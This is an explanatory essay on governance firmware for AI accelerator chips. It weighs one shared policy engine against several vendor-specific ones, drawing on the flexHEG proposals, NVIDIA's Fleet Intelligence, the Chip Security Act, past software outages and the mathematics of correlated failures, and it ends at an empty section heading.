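# One shared policy engine or several: implementation diversity in governance firmware for AI chips

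## Governance firmware on AI chips and the choice between one engine and several

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's components, beneath the operating system and installed programs. Governance firmware would run on or beside an accelerator, check how people use the chip and, in some versions, stop the chip when a use breaks the rules. Researchers have proposed it as a way to detect smuggled chips, to let rival states verify each other's promises about AI training, and to confine powerful models to approved machines.

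No governance firmware runs across AI chips from several vendors today, and much of its design is undecided, including whether all vendors should share one implementation or each should write its own. If they share one, auditors have only one body of code to examine, but any defect in it is in every chip. If each vendor writes its own, a defect may be confined to one vendor's products, unless other vendors make the same mistake, but auditors have to verify every version. Because no such system exists, most of the evidence on this choice comes from other kinds of software and applies to AI chips only by analogy.

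### From a measurement to "run" or "stop"

Such a system includes a ruleset and a policy engine. The ruleset contains the rules and reaches the chip as updatable data. A government that lowers a threshold, for example, changes the ruleset. The policy engine, or engine, is the code that reads the ruleset and the chip's measurements and decides whether the chip may run. A programmer would change this code to repair a faulty counter.

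In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose, among other rules, that a chip must have an unexpired licence to run any computation above a set size. The natural measure of size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications used to train a model. Suppose a company starts a long training run on chips with this rule.

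The sequence begins at power-on with the root of trust, which is the hardware and first code that a device relies on to check everything loaded afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections for this stage. Secure Boot allows the device to run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback Protection also compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects old releases, so that an attacker cannot reinstall a version with a known vulnerability.

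Once running, the engine loads the ruleset and checks that the right parties have approved it. When training starts, the engine keeps a running total of operations. A large run spreads over many chips, which also have to exchange authenticated counts and add them up. While the total stays below the threshold, the verdict is "run". Once it passes the threshold, the engine checks for a licence, verifies the signature on it and compares the expiry date with a trusted clock. The verdict is then "run" if the licence is valid and "stop" otherwise. Developers could make an honest mistake at each step, such as writing a counter that misses one type of operation or a date routine that mishandles the end of February.

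Some schemes would only report. In attestation, a device gives an outsider evidence of what it is and what code it runs by signing its measurements with a key that only genuine hardware should hold. A verifier then compares the measurements with the values it expects. NVIDIA offers this for its recent data-centre GPUs through its Fleet Intelligence service. A software agent on the host computer collects measurements from the GPU at run time, signed using certificates on the device that rest on NVIDIA's root of trust. A remote NVIDIA service compares them with reference values generated when the company builds the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail to the operator's dashboard. The agent is read-only, so a fail does not halt anything.

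An engine that can stop a chip can make a false block, stopping a chip that the rules allow to run, or a false permit, letting a chip run when the rules forbid it. An engine that only reports can similarly report a violation that never happened or a clean result despite a violation. A false block comes to light much sooner, because it idles expensive hardware at once and the owner will complain. A false permit causes no trouble on the machine, and the operator who benefits from it may keep quiet. One of the 25 requirements Petrie and Aarne set for their design is that false positives be rare, because false alarms from rule checks or tamper sensors would disrupt the developers who use the chips.

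Both terms refer only to errors in applying the ruleset. If an official enters the wrong threshold and the engine applies it faithfully, the engine has made neither error, however bad the outcome. A second engine reading the same ruleset would apply the same wrong threshold.

### The flexHEG proposal

Petrie and colleagues call their design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the three reports commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and published in April 2025 broaden it somewhat. The reports start from a diplomatic problem. Competing states might accept limits on AI development if they could check that their rivals kept to them, but an inspector whom all of them would trust inside their data centres is very hard to find. FlexHEG would replace the inspector with a device that every party can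 examine.

The device has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor, where the policy engine would run, is a small auxiliary processor between the accelerator and the outside. It has access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction and to some of the accelerator's internal state. The enclosure surrounds both chips. If somebody tries to open it, a detection system wipes the secret keys, and in an optional configuration it also blows microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The separation also limits the harm a software defect could do, since a faulty engine might idle many chips but should not be able to blow the fuses.

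Enforcement is optional in this design. An owner might use the guarantee processor only to make a verifiable claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute. Where the firmware does enforce a ruleset, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set and change it.

Petrie and colleagues lean towards a common design. They write that the guarantee processor would "ideally" be open source, standardised and general-purpose, and they want the whole mechanism open to audit. They argue that a state will rely on the device only if its own experts can look for backdoors. A standard processor need not carry a single engine, since several teams could write engines for the same hardware. Still, each additional engine would also have to be audited, so the proposal's emphasis on open inspection gives little encouragement to write several.

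Under the proposal, guarantee processors could also have to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and a processor that missed the deadline would block its accelerator from operating. The interval would be programmable, so the parties could shorten or lengthen it. The deadline is meant to improve security by forcing repairs and rule changes onto every device, including devices whose owners would rather keep the old version. But a long enough failure of the update service would also stop chips whose users had done nothing wrong, whereas an ordinary computer that misses an update keeps running its old code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers longer lifetimes for an update when the approving parties disagree, and a baseline ruleset to fall back on.

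How the functions get onto accelerators affects how many engines there would be. Petrie and Aarne compare four options, mainly for speed and security:

- Hardware inside the chip or on its circuit board gives the best protection but needs the manufacturer's help. They estimate that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass before such chips displaced the others in frontier development. Deep integration also makes a design harder to audit from outside and harder to move to another vendor's accelerator, although a self-contained open-source block would ease both problems.
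- A retrofitted component, such as a replacement for the network interface controller that connects a chip to its neighbours, could come from a third party.
- New firmware for existing components is quicker, but Secure Boot means that it needs the signature of the company that controls the component.
- Software on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators is the most straightforward for outsiders to write and much the easiest for an operator to modify or replace.

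A third party could sell the same retrofit to the customers of several vendors, giving them a common engine. But outsiders cannot install their own code on proprietary chips, so a government that wanted firmware-level enforcement quickly would probably end up with at least one engine per vendor, even if nobody had argued for diversity.

### Three routes to a design that rivals would trust

Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would have to settle on a trusted design, perhaps after quickly setting an interim standard based on existing technology. They describe three ways the body could arrive at that design, which it could combine.

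One option is to adapt the security modules and tamper-resistant hardware already on the market, which looks cheap and fast. But manufacturers often integrate security functions with their other proprietary systems, so a government could not easily order a competitor to copy those functions alone. Commercial products also face weaker attackers than a treaty would, and their makers rush them to market. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in components from non-profit, open-source projects. A suspicious state might still fear that someone had planted a weakness in these components at the design stage. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

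It could instead organise a new design as a joint project. Each participant would have to justify each choice to partners who do not trust it, which makes a planted weakness much harder to pass off as a normal engineering decision. Aarne and Petrie think this route matters most for the enclosure. Physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography, and engineers cannot prove it correct as they sometimes can with code. Firmware and the logical design of the guarantee processor are better candidates for adapting an existing design and verifying it afterwards.

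If two blocs of countries cannot collaborate, the remaining option is redundancy. Each bloc could supply its own version of a component, such as a security processor built to a shared specification, and the device would lock down whenever the two outputs differed. A backdoor in one version would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. In a variant of this approach, each bloc designs the enclosure for the chips that the other uses. Aarne and Petrie reject this for the guarantee processor because a bloc could plant flaws in the licensing mechanism and later use them to restrict its rival's chips.

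The first two routes end in a single shared design. The third comes closest to an argument for several engines, but Aarne and Petrie offer it as a remedy for distrust between states, not for correlated bugs. Redundancy works against backdoors because the two blocs have opposed interests, so neither would knowingly plant a weakness that the other wants. Opposed interests do not prevent honest mistakes, however, because two teams that have never met can misread the same ambiguous sentence in their shared specification, and both processors will then give the same wrong answer. How often that happens has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the case for redundancy between hostile blocs.

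In the redundant design, every chip carries two processors and compares them. If each vendor writes its own engine instead, every chip still has only one, and the engines vary only across the fleet. A defect in one vendor's engine may then leave other vendors' chips unaffected, but nothing on the affected chips will catch it.

### What exists in December 2026

The tools in use today are much more modest than flexHEG. Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's product for its own chips. It supports three generations of the company's data-centre hardware and offers attestation on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. NVIDIA first presented it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, mainly to monitor power, temperature and faults. It can also help locate chips. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) recounts an earlier Reuters report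 that NVIDIA could estimate which country a chip is in from the time the chip takes to communicate with the company's servers.

Participation has since become less voluntary. In early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg story. NVIDIA went further on 30 November. Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* reports that the company will require "neocloud" providers (cloud firms that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs by NVIDIA's count, which CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* repeats, and the US Commerce Department would use the results in its audits.

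Fleet Intelligence therefore has several of the pieces described above (measurements, a root of trust, attestation) but no engine that can stop a chip. According to Exame, NVIDIA says that its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism and that the monitoring does not change how they run. A defect in the service could produce wrong reports about many customers at once, but not a false block.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing that they have not been diverted to countries such as China. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By 11 November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early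 December Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people, that the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the final package. Congress had not yet published or voted on that package.

Nothing in the earlier texts suggests a common implementation. The original Senate bill (US Congress) defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's version at length. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads that version as a list of about four options, including periodic inspections, from which the Commerce Department would choose.

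A later version, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which one of the bill's sponsors offered in June, is looser still. It would let the Secretary of Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties. Its definition of these mechanisms includes on-site audits, location checks that time a signal's round trip, and "attestations" in the everyday sense of a company vouching that it can account for all its chips. The amendment adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, or a location check that would need physical changes to the hardware. These provisions call for reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted but leave the means open, and none of them specifies a common implementation.

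The final wording is uncertain until Congress publishes it, but Eastland's sources describe the changes to the bill as minimal, and her summary of the Act mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring as alternatives. If the final text keeps that choice, a chip designer could comply with its own tool, and the likely near-term result is a set of vendor-specific reporting systems. A shared engine would emerge only if a regulator or a group of vendors decided to build one.

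### Where designs can be uniform or diverse

Choosing between one policy engine and several involves multiple decisions. A governance system has at least six layers at which vendors' chips can be alike or different, and a choice at one layer does not determine the others.

| Layer | What it is | If all vendors share it | If each vendor has its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The document that defines how an engine must behave | Every team inherits the same gaps and ambiguities | Engines may disagree about what a rule means |
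| Ruleset | Thresholds, licences and lists of approved parties, as data | One wrong entry misleads every correct engine | The same workload may be lawful on one chip and forbidden on another |
| Engine | The code that applies the ruleset | One defect is present on every chip | Defects may differ, and each engine needs its own verification |
| Libraries | Ready-made code inside the engine, for instance for cryptography or dates | Separately written engines can contain the same fault | Vendors write, and auditors read, more code |
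| Root of trust | The hardware and first code that check the rest | One flaw undermines the checks on every chip | Auditors must assess each vendor's hardware |
| Update service | The servers and signing keys that deliver new code and rules | An outage or a bad release reaches the whole fleet | There are more keys to protect, and versions drift apart |

Some sharing is hard to avoid. If the law is the same for every vendor, the rulesets must have the same content, and engines can apply that content consistently only if their programmers work from the same interpretation of it. The top two layers will therefore tend towards uniformity even in a system designed to be diverse. The lower layers can also become uniform if vendors buy or reuse the same components. For example, three vendors could each write an engine from scratch but build it on the same open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra.

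## How one defect reaches every chip that runs the same engine

A mistake in a policy engine has no effect until the chip meets the conditions that expose it. Reliability engineers therefore distinguish the mistake from its consequences. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) defines a fault as the mistake itself, an error as the wrong internal state that results when the fault is activated, and a failure as an error that is visible from outside. An engine can contain a fault for years while passing every test and giving correct verdicts.

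Hardware tends to wear out one chip at a time, but identical copies of a program give the same wrong answer to the same input. Chips that run the same engine therefore fail together when a trigger reaches them all at once. The trigger might be a new ruleset that uses a feature no earlier one used, a date the programmers never considered, or the expiry of a licence that many chips depend on. It might also be an unusual measurement, for example if developers start training in a number format that the engine's counter does not recognise. The repair then has to reach the chips through whatever part of the software still works.

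### From a fault to a false block or a false permit

Suppose a regulator issues a ruleset with a new type of licence, valid for a whole group of companies, and the engine crashes when reading one, leaving the chip without a verdict. If the chip's designers made "stop" the default (engineers call this failing closed), the crash causes a false block on every chip with a valid licence, whereas a default of "run" (failing open) causes a false permit on every chip without one. FlexHEG tends towards failing closed, since a guarantee processor that misses its update deadline blocks its accelerator.

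Recovering from a false block could be harder on such a chip than on an ordinary computer. A technician cannot open the enclosure and rewrite the memory, because opening it wipes the keys. Rollback Protection rejects old releases, so to return to the last working version, the developers would have to reissue its code under a new version number and get it signed again. If the engine itself installs updates but crashes at start-up, it cannot install its own repair. A small separate program that only loads signed firmware would solve that problem, but every chip would then share that program too.

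A false permit is harder to notice. If the counter misses operations in the new number format, all the chips report totals that are too low, and large training runs pass the threshold without a licence check. The fault may last until an auditor compares the engine's total with an independent estimate. The repair is then easy to install because the chips are all running, but it comes too late for any model already trained.

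### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that companies install on their computers to detect intrusions. Its sensor, the part that runs on each machine, separates code from data much as a governance system would separate the engine from the ruleset. The code changes with each sensor release. Between releases, CrowdStrike sends out data files that describe new attack techniques, and an interpreter in the sensor applies the files.

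CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. This version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the interpreter never looked for the missing value.

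On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific match in field 21. When the interpreter looked for a value that did not exist, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory. This crashed Windows because this part of the sensor runs inside the core of the operating system.

CrowdStrike had tested the code several times. Its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the last field, and its stress-test rule also matched any value. A separate validator checked the new rules before release, but it used the figure of 21 from the definition without checking that the sensor would supply that many. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, since each either avoided the faulty path or relied on the faulty definition.

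Microsoft put the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. The sensor loads early during start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early, so a restarted machine could crash again before it fetched a corrected file. The remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the faulty file. Someone had to do this by hand on every computer unless the organisation could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the sensors were back online.

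The incident's best argument for several engines is that it affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. The others had the same operating system but did not run this sensor with this file, so they kept working. If every accelerator ran the same engine, a comparable fault could leave none of them working.

### Azure, 29 February 2012

A date triggered the failure in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, without anyone having to send an input. Azure customers rent virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical servers). Microsoft had divided the servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controlling software, to keep certain errors inside one cluster.

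Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that each virtual machine for customers' applications contained a small program called the guest agent. When a new virtual machine started, the agent created a security certificate valid for one year, calculating the expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist, so certificate creation failed and the agent shut down.

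Azure's automatic repairs then spread the problem. Software on the server waited 25 minutes for the agent, restarted the virtual machine and, after three failures in a row, reported a hardware fault. The cluster's controller then recreated that server's virtual machines on healthy servers. Each one needed a new certificate there and failed again, so the controller marked more working servers as faulty. A safety limit eventually halted automatic repairs in the worst-hit clusters.

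The division into clusters did not limit the failure, because every cluster that used the guest agent ran the same date calculation and reached midnight at the same time. Many clusters were halfway through an upgrade and had two versions of the agent, but both versions contained the bug. Storage clusters were unaffected because they did not use the agent. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available at reduced capacity, because only new virtual machines needed a new certificate.

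Microsoft's engineers found the bug in under three hours. They tried the repair for most clusters on one production cluster before releasing it to the rest. Seven clusters had only just begun the upgrade and needed a different package. For these, the engineers skipped the usual gradual rollout and updated every server at once. The package contained a networking component that did not work with the older software around it. Their test had not covered the network connection, so they missed the problem, and the update cut off every virtual machine in the seven clusters, including the healthy ones.

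A policy engine could contain the same mistakes. If it set each licence's expiry date by adding one to the year, then on 29 February 2028 it would produce 29 February 2029, a date that does not exist, on every chip that ran it. If this left a large part of the world's AI hardware idle, the engine's developers would also be under heavy pressure to rush a repair to every chip at once.

### Gradual release and triggers that arrive everywhere at once

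After its failure, CrowdStrike began to release data files in stages. A new file goes to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, with a pause at each stage to watch for trouble. If the company had done this in July 2024, the first group would probably have crashed and the rest would never have received the file. The method works only if the operator controls when each machine encounters the trigger and the damage shows quickly. A bad ruleset that causes a false block on a chip meets both conditions. If the same ruleset caused a false permit, the first group would appear healthy, and the operator would move on to the next stage.

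Releasing code gradually does not contain a defect if the data that triggers it reaches every region at once. Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks requests to Google Cloud against policies and quotas, a job similar to a policy engine's. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had introduced new code region by region without trouble, because only a particular kind of policy change would make the faulty part run. When a change of that kind arrived with blank fields, Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds and Service Control crashed in every region. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said that a feature flag, which turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault before general release. Google's engineers found the cause within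 ten minutes, but BTW Media's *One policy, every region* describes the recovery as long and uneven.

Releasing software in stages doesn't stagger a failure triggered by a date, because the date reaches every machine at once. However slowly Microsoft had introduced the guest agent, each group of servers would have looked healthy until the leap day. Expiry dates can have the same effect. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* records that a single expired certificate interrupted encrypted traffic to Azure's storage service worldwide.

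Developers can guard against such faults by running test chips with the clock set forward. Regulators could also stagger licences so that they do not all expire on the same day. Rulesets are harder to stagger, because rival states would probably want a new limit to bind all of them at the same time. Even if the file reached the chips in stages, a rule that took effect everywhere at midnight would trigger the fault on every chip at once. A few volunteers would have to apply the rule early to give any warning.

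### The monoculture debate

Security specialists were arguing about uniformity long before the CrowdStrike failure. They call a population of machines that mostly run the same code a software monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products had become a security risk. Geer restated the case in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), writing that an attack can turn each victim into a new attacker and spreads most easily when all the machines are identical. Freedom to Tinker (2004) added that common products are more attractive targets.

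A shared engine is an attractive target because one working exploit could defeat the rules on every vendor's chips. Worm-like spread from machine to machine matters less, because an accidental defect is already on every chip that runs the engine, and an update or a date triggers it.

Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in the same piece, objected that diversity costs money. He noted that an airline standardises its fleet to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could then ground all its aircraft. Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 report's seven authors, criticised it in *Software Monoculture* in 2010. He agreed about the cost and added that computers with the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. He wrote that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. His argument is weaker for governance firmware,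 which would be designed to remove such differences. The update deadline alone would push every chip towards the same version.

Schneier's other objection was that two or three alternatives give very little diversity compared with a natural population. Bradner (2004) had similarly argued that ten unrelated operating systems would leave about a tenth of an organisation's machines exposed to any one flaw, but that buyers had no more than three realistic choices. The market for AI accelerators is also concentrated. If one vendor supplies most of the fleet, a defect in its engine is nearly as damaging as a defect in a shared one. Even so, a second engine could be well worth having as protection against accidents, because it might keep a substantial minority of chips running. This would benefit the world's supply of computing as a whole, but a company that had bought only the failed brand would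 still have no working accelerators.

The most detailed case for uniformity came out of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. In the workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argue that whether uniformity helps depends on the type of attack. It helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can prepare one careful configuration and lock it, but it makes attacks on software bugs worse, since every machine has the same bugs. Diversity makes it easier to exploit the trust between machines on a network, because the attacker can pick the weakest system and use it to reach the others.

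In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) said they believed poor configuration was the most common weakness, although the workshop had no data to confirm this. They advised the Air Force to add automated diversity, which uses a tool to randomly rearrange each copy of a program, for instance where it keeps things in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on one exact layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity was a very sensible defence.

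Their argument about configuration supports central control of the firmware more than it supports a single engine. The Air Force was choosing between one expert configuration and thousands of machines that local staff had set up differently. Chip vendors with separate engines could each ship a locked configuration. Automated diversity would make a shared engine harder to break into, but it wouldn't protect against mistakes in the logic. The rearranged copies all do the same thing, so each would still add one to the year on a leap day. The crashes that automated diversity causes would also matter more on a chip that fails closed, because an attempted break-in would cause a false block.

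Uniformity can also help defenders notice a fault. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that many copies of one program monitor for flaws together and share alerts. Chips with a shared engine could do this for a fault that appears on a few of them first, such as one that depends on an unusual workload. The alert would come too late for a leap-day fault that hits all the chips at once, and a false permit might produce no sign that the chips could detect.

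Both sides of the debate were concerned mainly with attackers, but the outages at CrowdStrike, Azure and Google were accidents. So was a more recent outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Cloudflare was running two generations of its proxy, the software that handles the traffic. On 18 November 2025, the company sent its machines a data file for identifying bots, or automated visitors. An error had doubled the file's size and taken it past a built-in limit. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, the newer proxy returned error pages, while the older one kept working but gave visitors a bot score of zero, so customers who filtered on the score turned away real people. Both implementations failed because of the same file, though the older one's failure was less obvious.

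## The arithmetic of correlated failure across a fleet

One file broke both of Cloudflare's proxies, even though they were different generations of software. How well a second policy engine would protect a fleet of accelerators depends on how often engines fail together like this and on how many of the chips run each engine. A few formulas relate these quantities, but nobody yet has measurements from policy engines to use in them.

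Engineers use diverse software in two ways that need different arithmetic. In N-version programming, several programs process the same input and the machine acts on the majority answer. One wrong answer out of three does no harm, so voting can reduce the number of wrong verdicts. A mixed fleet has one engine per chip and no vote, so diversity can only limit how many chips fail at once. Most of the theory comes from work on voting systems for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but its starting point, the probability that two programs fail on the same input, matters just as much for a mixed fleet.

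### The average loss and the spread of losses

Suppose a regulator sends a new ruleset to every accelerator. Each engine has the same probability p of failing on the update, and a failure here means a false block on every chip that runs that engine. The engines' shares of total computing capacity, s₁, s₂ and so on, add up to 1.

On average, failures of the first engine stop s₁ × p of the fleet's capacity, failures of the second stop s₂ × p, and so on. Because the shares add up to 1, the expected loss is p however many engines there are. If p is 1%, a single shared engine stops the whole fleet on one update in a hundred. Ten engines with equal shares that failed independently would stop a tenth of the fleet on roughly one update in ten. Both fleets lose an average of 1% of their capacity per update.

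Anyone who cares only about the average therefore has no reason to pay for a second engine. The case for a second engine depends on large outages doing disproportionate harm. That seems likely, because users who lose their accelerators can try to rent others if a tenth of the world's supply stops, but not if all of it does.

The variance, which is the average squared distance between the loss and its mean, captures this difference. An engine that either works or fails has a variance of p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two engines, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the fleet's loss then has two parts:

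- Each engine contributes its own variance, weighted by the square of its share. Together these contributions come to p(1 − p)H, where H is the sum of the squared shares.
- Each pairing of two different engines contributes the product of their shares times r × p(1 − p). Squaring the sum of the shares gives 1, and the squared terms account for H of that, so the products of different shares add up to 1 − H.

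Adding the two parts gives the formula for the whole fleet:

Variance of the loss = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)]

If r is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the fleet is as exposed as if it ran a single engine. If r is 0, the bracket equals H, which economists call the Herfindahl index of market concentration. If four engines each run on a quarter of the fleet, H is 0.25. If one runs on 70% and the other three on 10% each, H is 0.52.

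The reciprocal, 1/H, is the effective number of engines: the number of equal-sized, independent engines that would give the same variance. It is 4 for the four equal engines but only 1.9 for the lopsided fleet. A correlation of r lowers it further, to 1/[H + r(1 − H)]. The bracketed term is always at least r, so with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand engines with tiny shares would give no more protection than ten independent ones.

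The formula assumes that all the engines are equally reliable. If they are not, the expected loss is the average of their failure probabilities, weighted by share. A mixed fleet could then lose more on average than a shared engine, for instance if vendors with small testing budgets wrote worse code. But nobody knows in advance how good a team's engine will be. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the results of software development vary widely, and they regard diversity as insurance against a single version that turns out to be unusually unreliable.

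### Why isolated teams still fail together

Keeping the teams from communicating is not enough to make r zero, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report.

Many different teams could have written an engine from the same specification. For an update x, let t(x) be the proportion of those teams whose engine would fail on it. Later writers call t the difficulty function. Its value might be close to zero for an ordinary threshold change and much higher for an update that takes effect on a leap day or depends on an ambiguous sentence in the specification.

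Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails on half of all tosses. Neither coin influences the other, but because both are always tossed under the same condition, they both land tails on 26% of tosses (the average of 0.4² and 0.6²) instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

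The general result takes only a few steps. Choose two teams and an update at random. Each team's overall probability of failure is the average difficulty, so p = E[t], where E means the average over all updates. For any particular update, the teams work separately, so the chance that both fail is t(x)². Averaging this over all updates gives E[t²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

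Probability that both fail = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t) = p² + Var(t)

If two engines failed independently, both would fail on the same update with probability p². Since a variance cannot be negative, they fail together at least that often, and more often unless every update is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee also point out that rare failures are not evidence of independence. If most inputs cause no failures and a few cause some teams' programs to fail, difficulty varies and the failures are correlated, however small p is.

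This result also gives the correlation in the fleet formula, r = Var(t) / [p(1 − p)]. The variance of the loss is then p(1 − p)H + Var(t)(1 − H). As the number of small vendors grows, H shrinks towards zero and only Var(t) remains. In such a fleet, the share of chips that an update stops is t(x). If 40% of teams would get an update wrong, about 40% of the fleet stops, and adding more teams does not reduce that share.

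Difficulty can vary even when the teams' mistakes are unrelated. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes how a program's logic can hide internal errors most of the time and expose them only under certain inputs. A policy engine would do this if it checked licences only for runs above the threshold. Suppose that 5% of runs are that large and that two engines have unrelated faults, each of which misjudges a tenth of the licences it reads. Each engine then fails on 0.5% of all runs. If these failures were independent, both engines would fail together on 0.0025% of runs. But both fail on a tenth of a tenth of the large runs, which is 0.05% of all runs, or twenty times as many. That multiple is 1 divided by 0.05, the share of runs that are checked, so it does not depend on how many mistakes the teams made. Engines that apply the same ruleset share the same threshold,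 so vendors could not easily avoid this correlation.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they tried invented distributions. In one, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only a tenth of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. A vote among five versions then fails about a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the improvement would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions under this distribution, compared with five if failures were independent.

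### Three engines and a small number of hard updates

Suppose a mixed fleet uses three engines, each running on a third of the chips and each failing on 1% of updates. If they failed independently, the chance that all three failed on the same update would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 2% of updates are hard, with a t of 0.4, and the rest are easy, with a t of about 0.00204. The average is still 1%, because 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.00204 = 0.01, so testing each engine on its own would still show a 1% failure rate. But all three engines now fail together with a probability of about 0.02 × 0.4³ = 0.00128, or about one update in 780. The easy updates add almost nothing to this figure.

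| Effect of an update | One shared engine | Three engines, independent | Three engines, 2% of updates hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips stop | 99% | 97.03% | 97.83% |
| A third of the chips stop | Cannot happen | 2.94% | 1.46% |
| Two thirds stop | Cannot happen | 0.03% | 0.58% |
| All the chips stop | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.13% |
| Average share of chips lost | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Three engines still make a total outage about eight times rarer than a shared engine does, which could easily justify a second and third engine. If the engines failed independently, a total outage would be ten thousand times rarer. Small failures become more frequent, because at least one of the three engines fails on 2.2% of updates, while the shared engine fails on 1%. That may be a good trade for false blocks, but it looks worse for false permits if an operator who wants to break the rules can choose which vendor's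 chips to use.

The correlation in this example is 0.31, so the three engines are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more engines would never raise that figure above 3.2. Eleven engines with this correlation would make a complete outage as rare as three independent engines would.

When one engine fails on an update, the others are also more likely to fail on it. Hard updates cause 80% of each engine's failures (0.02 × 0.4 out of 0.01), so the update is probably a hard one, and the chance that a second engine will fail on it rises from 1% to 32%. If one vendor's chips stop after receiving a new ruleset, a sensible regulator would hold the ruleset back from every vendor.

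These figures depend on the invented difficulties. To measure t for a single update, researchers would need to run it on many separately written engines, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate t for a new system. Experiments can at least count coincident failures directly. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 coincident failures among programs written by AI, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

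The model may also underestimate how often real vendors fail together. It assumes that, for any given update, one team's failure is independent of another's. Littlewood and colleagues write that even supporters of diversity might regard this as an unattainable ideal. Two vendors that had copied the same faulty date routine would violate the assumption and fail together more often than the formula predicts. The model also draws inputs at random from normal use, while an attacker would look for the inputs most likely to cause failures.

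### Different methods, different difficulties

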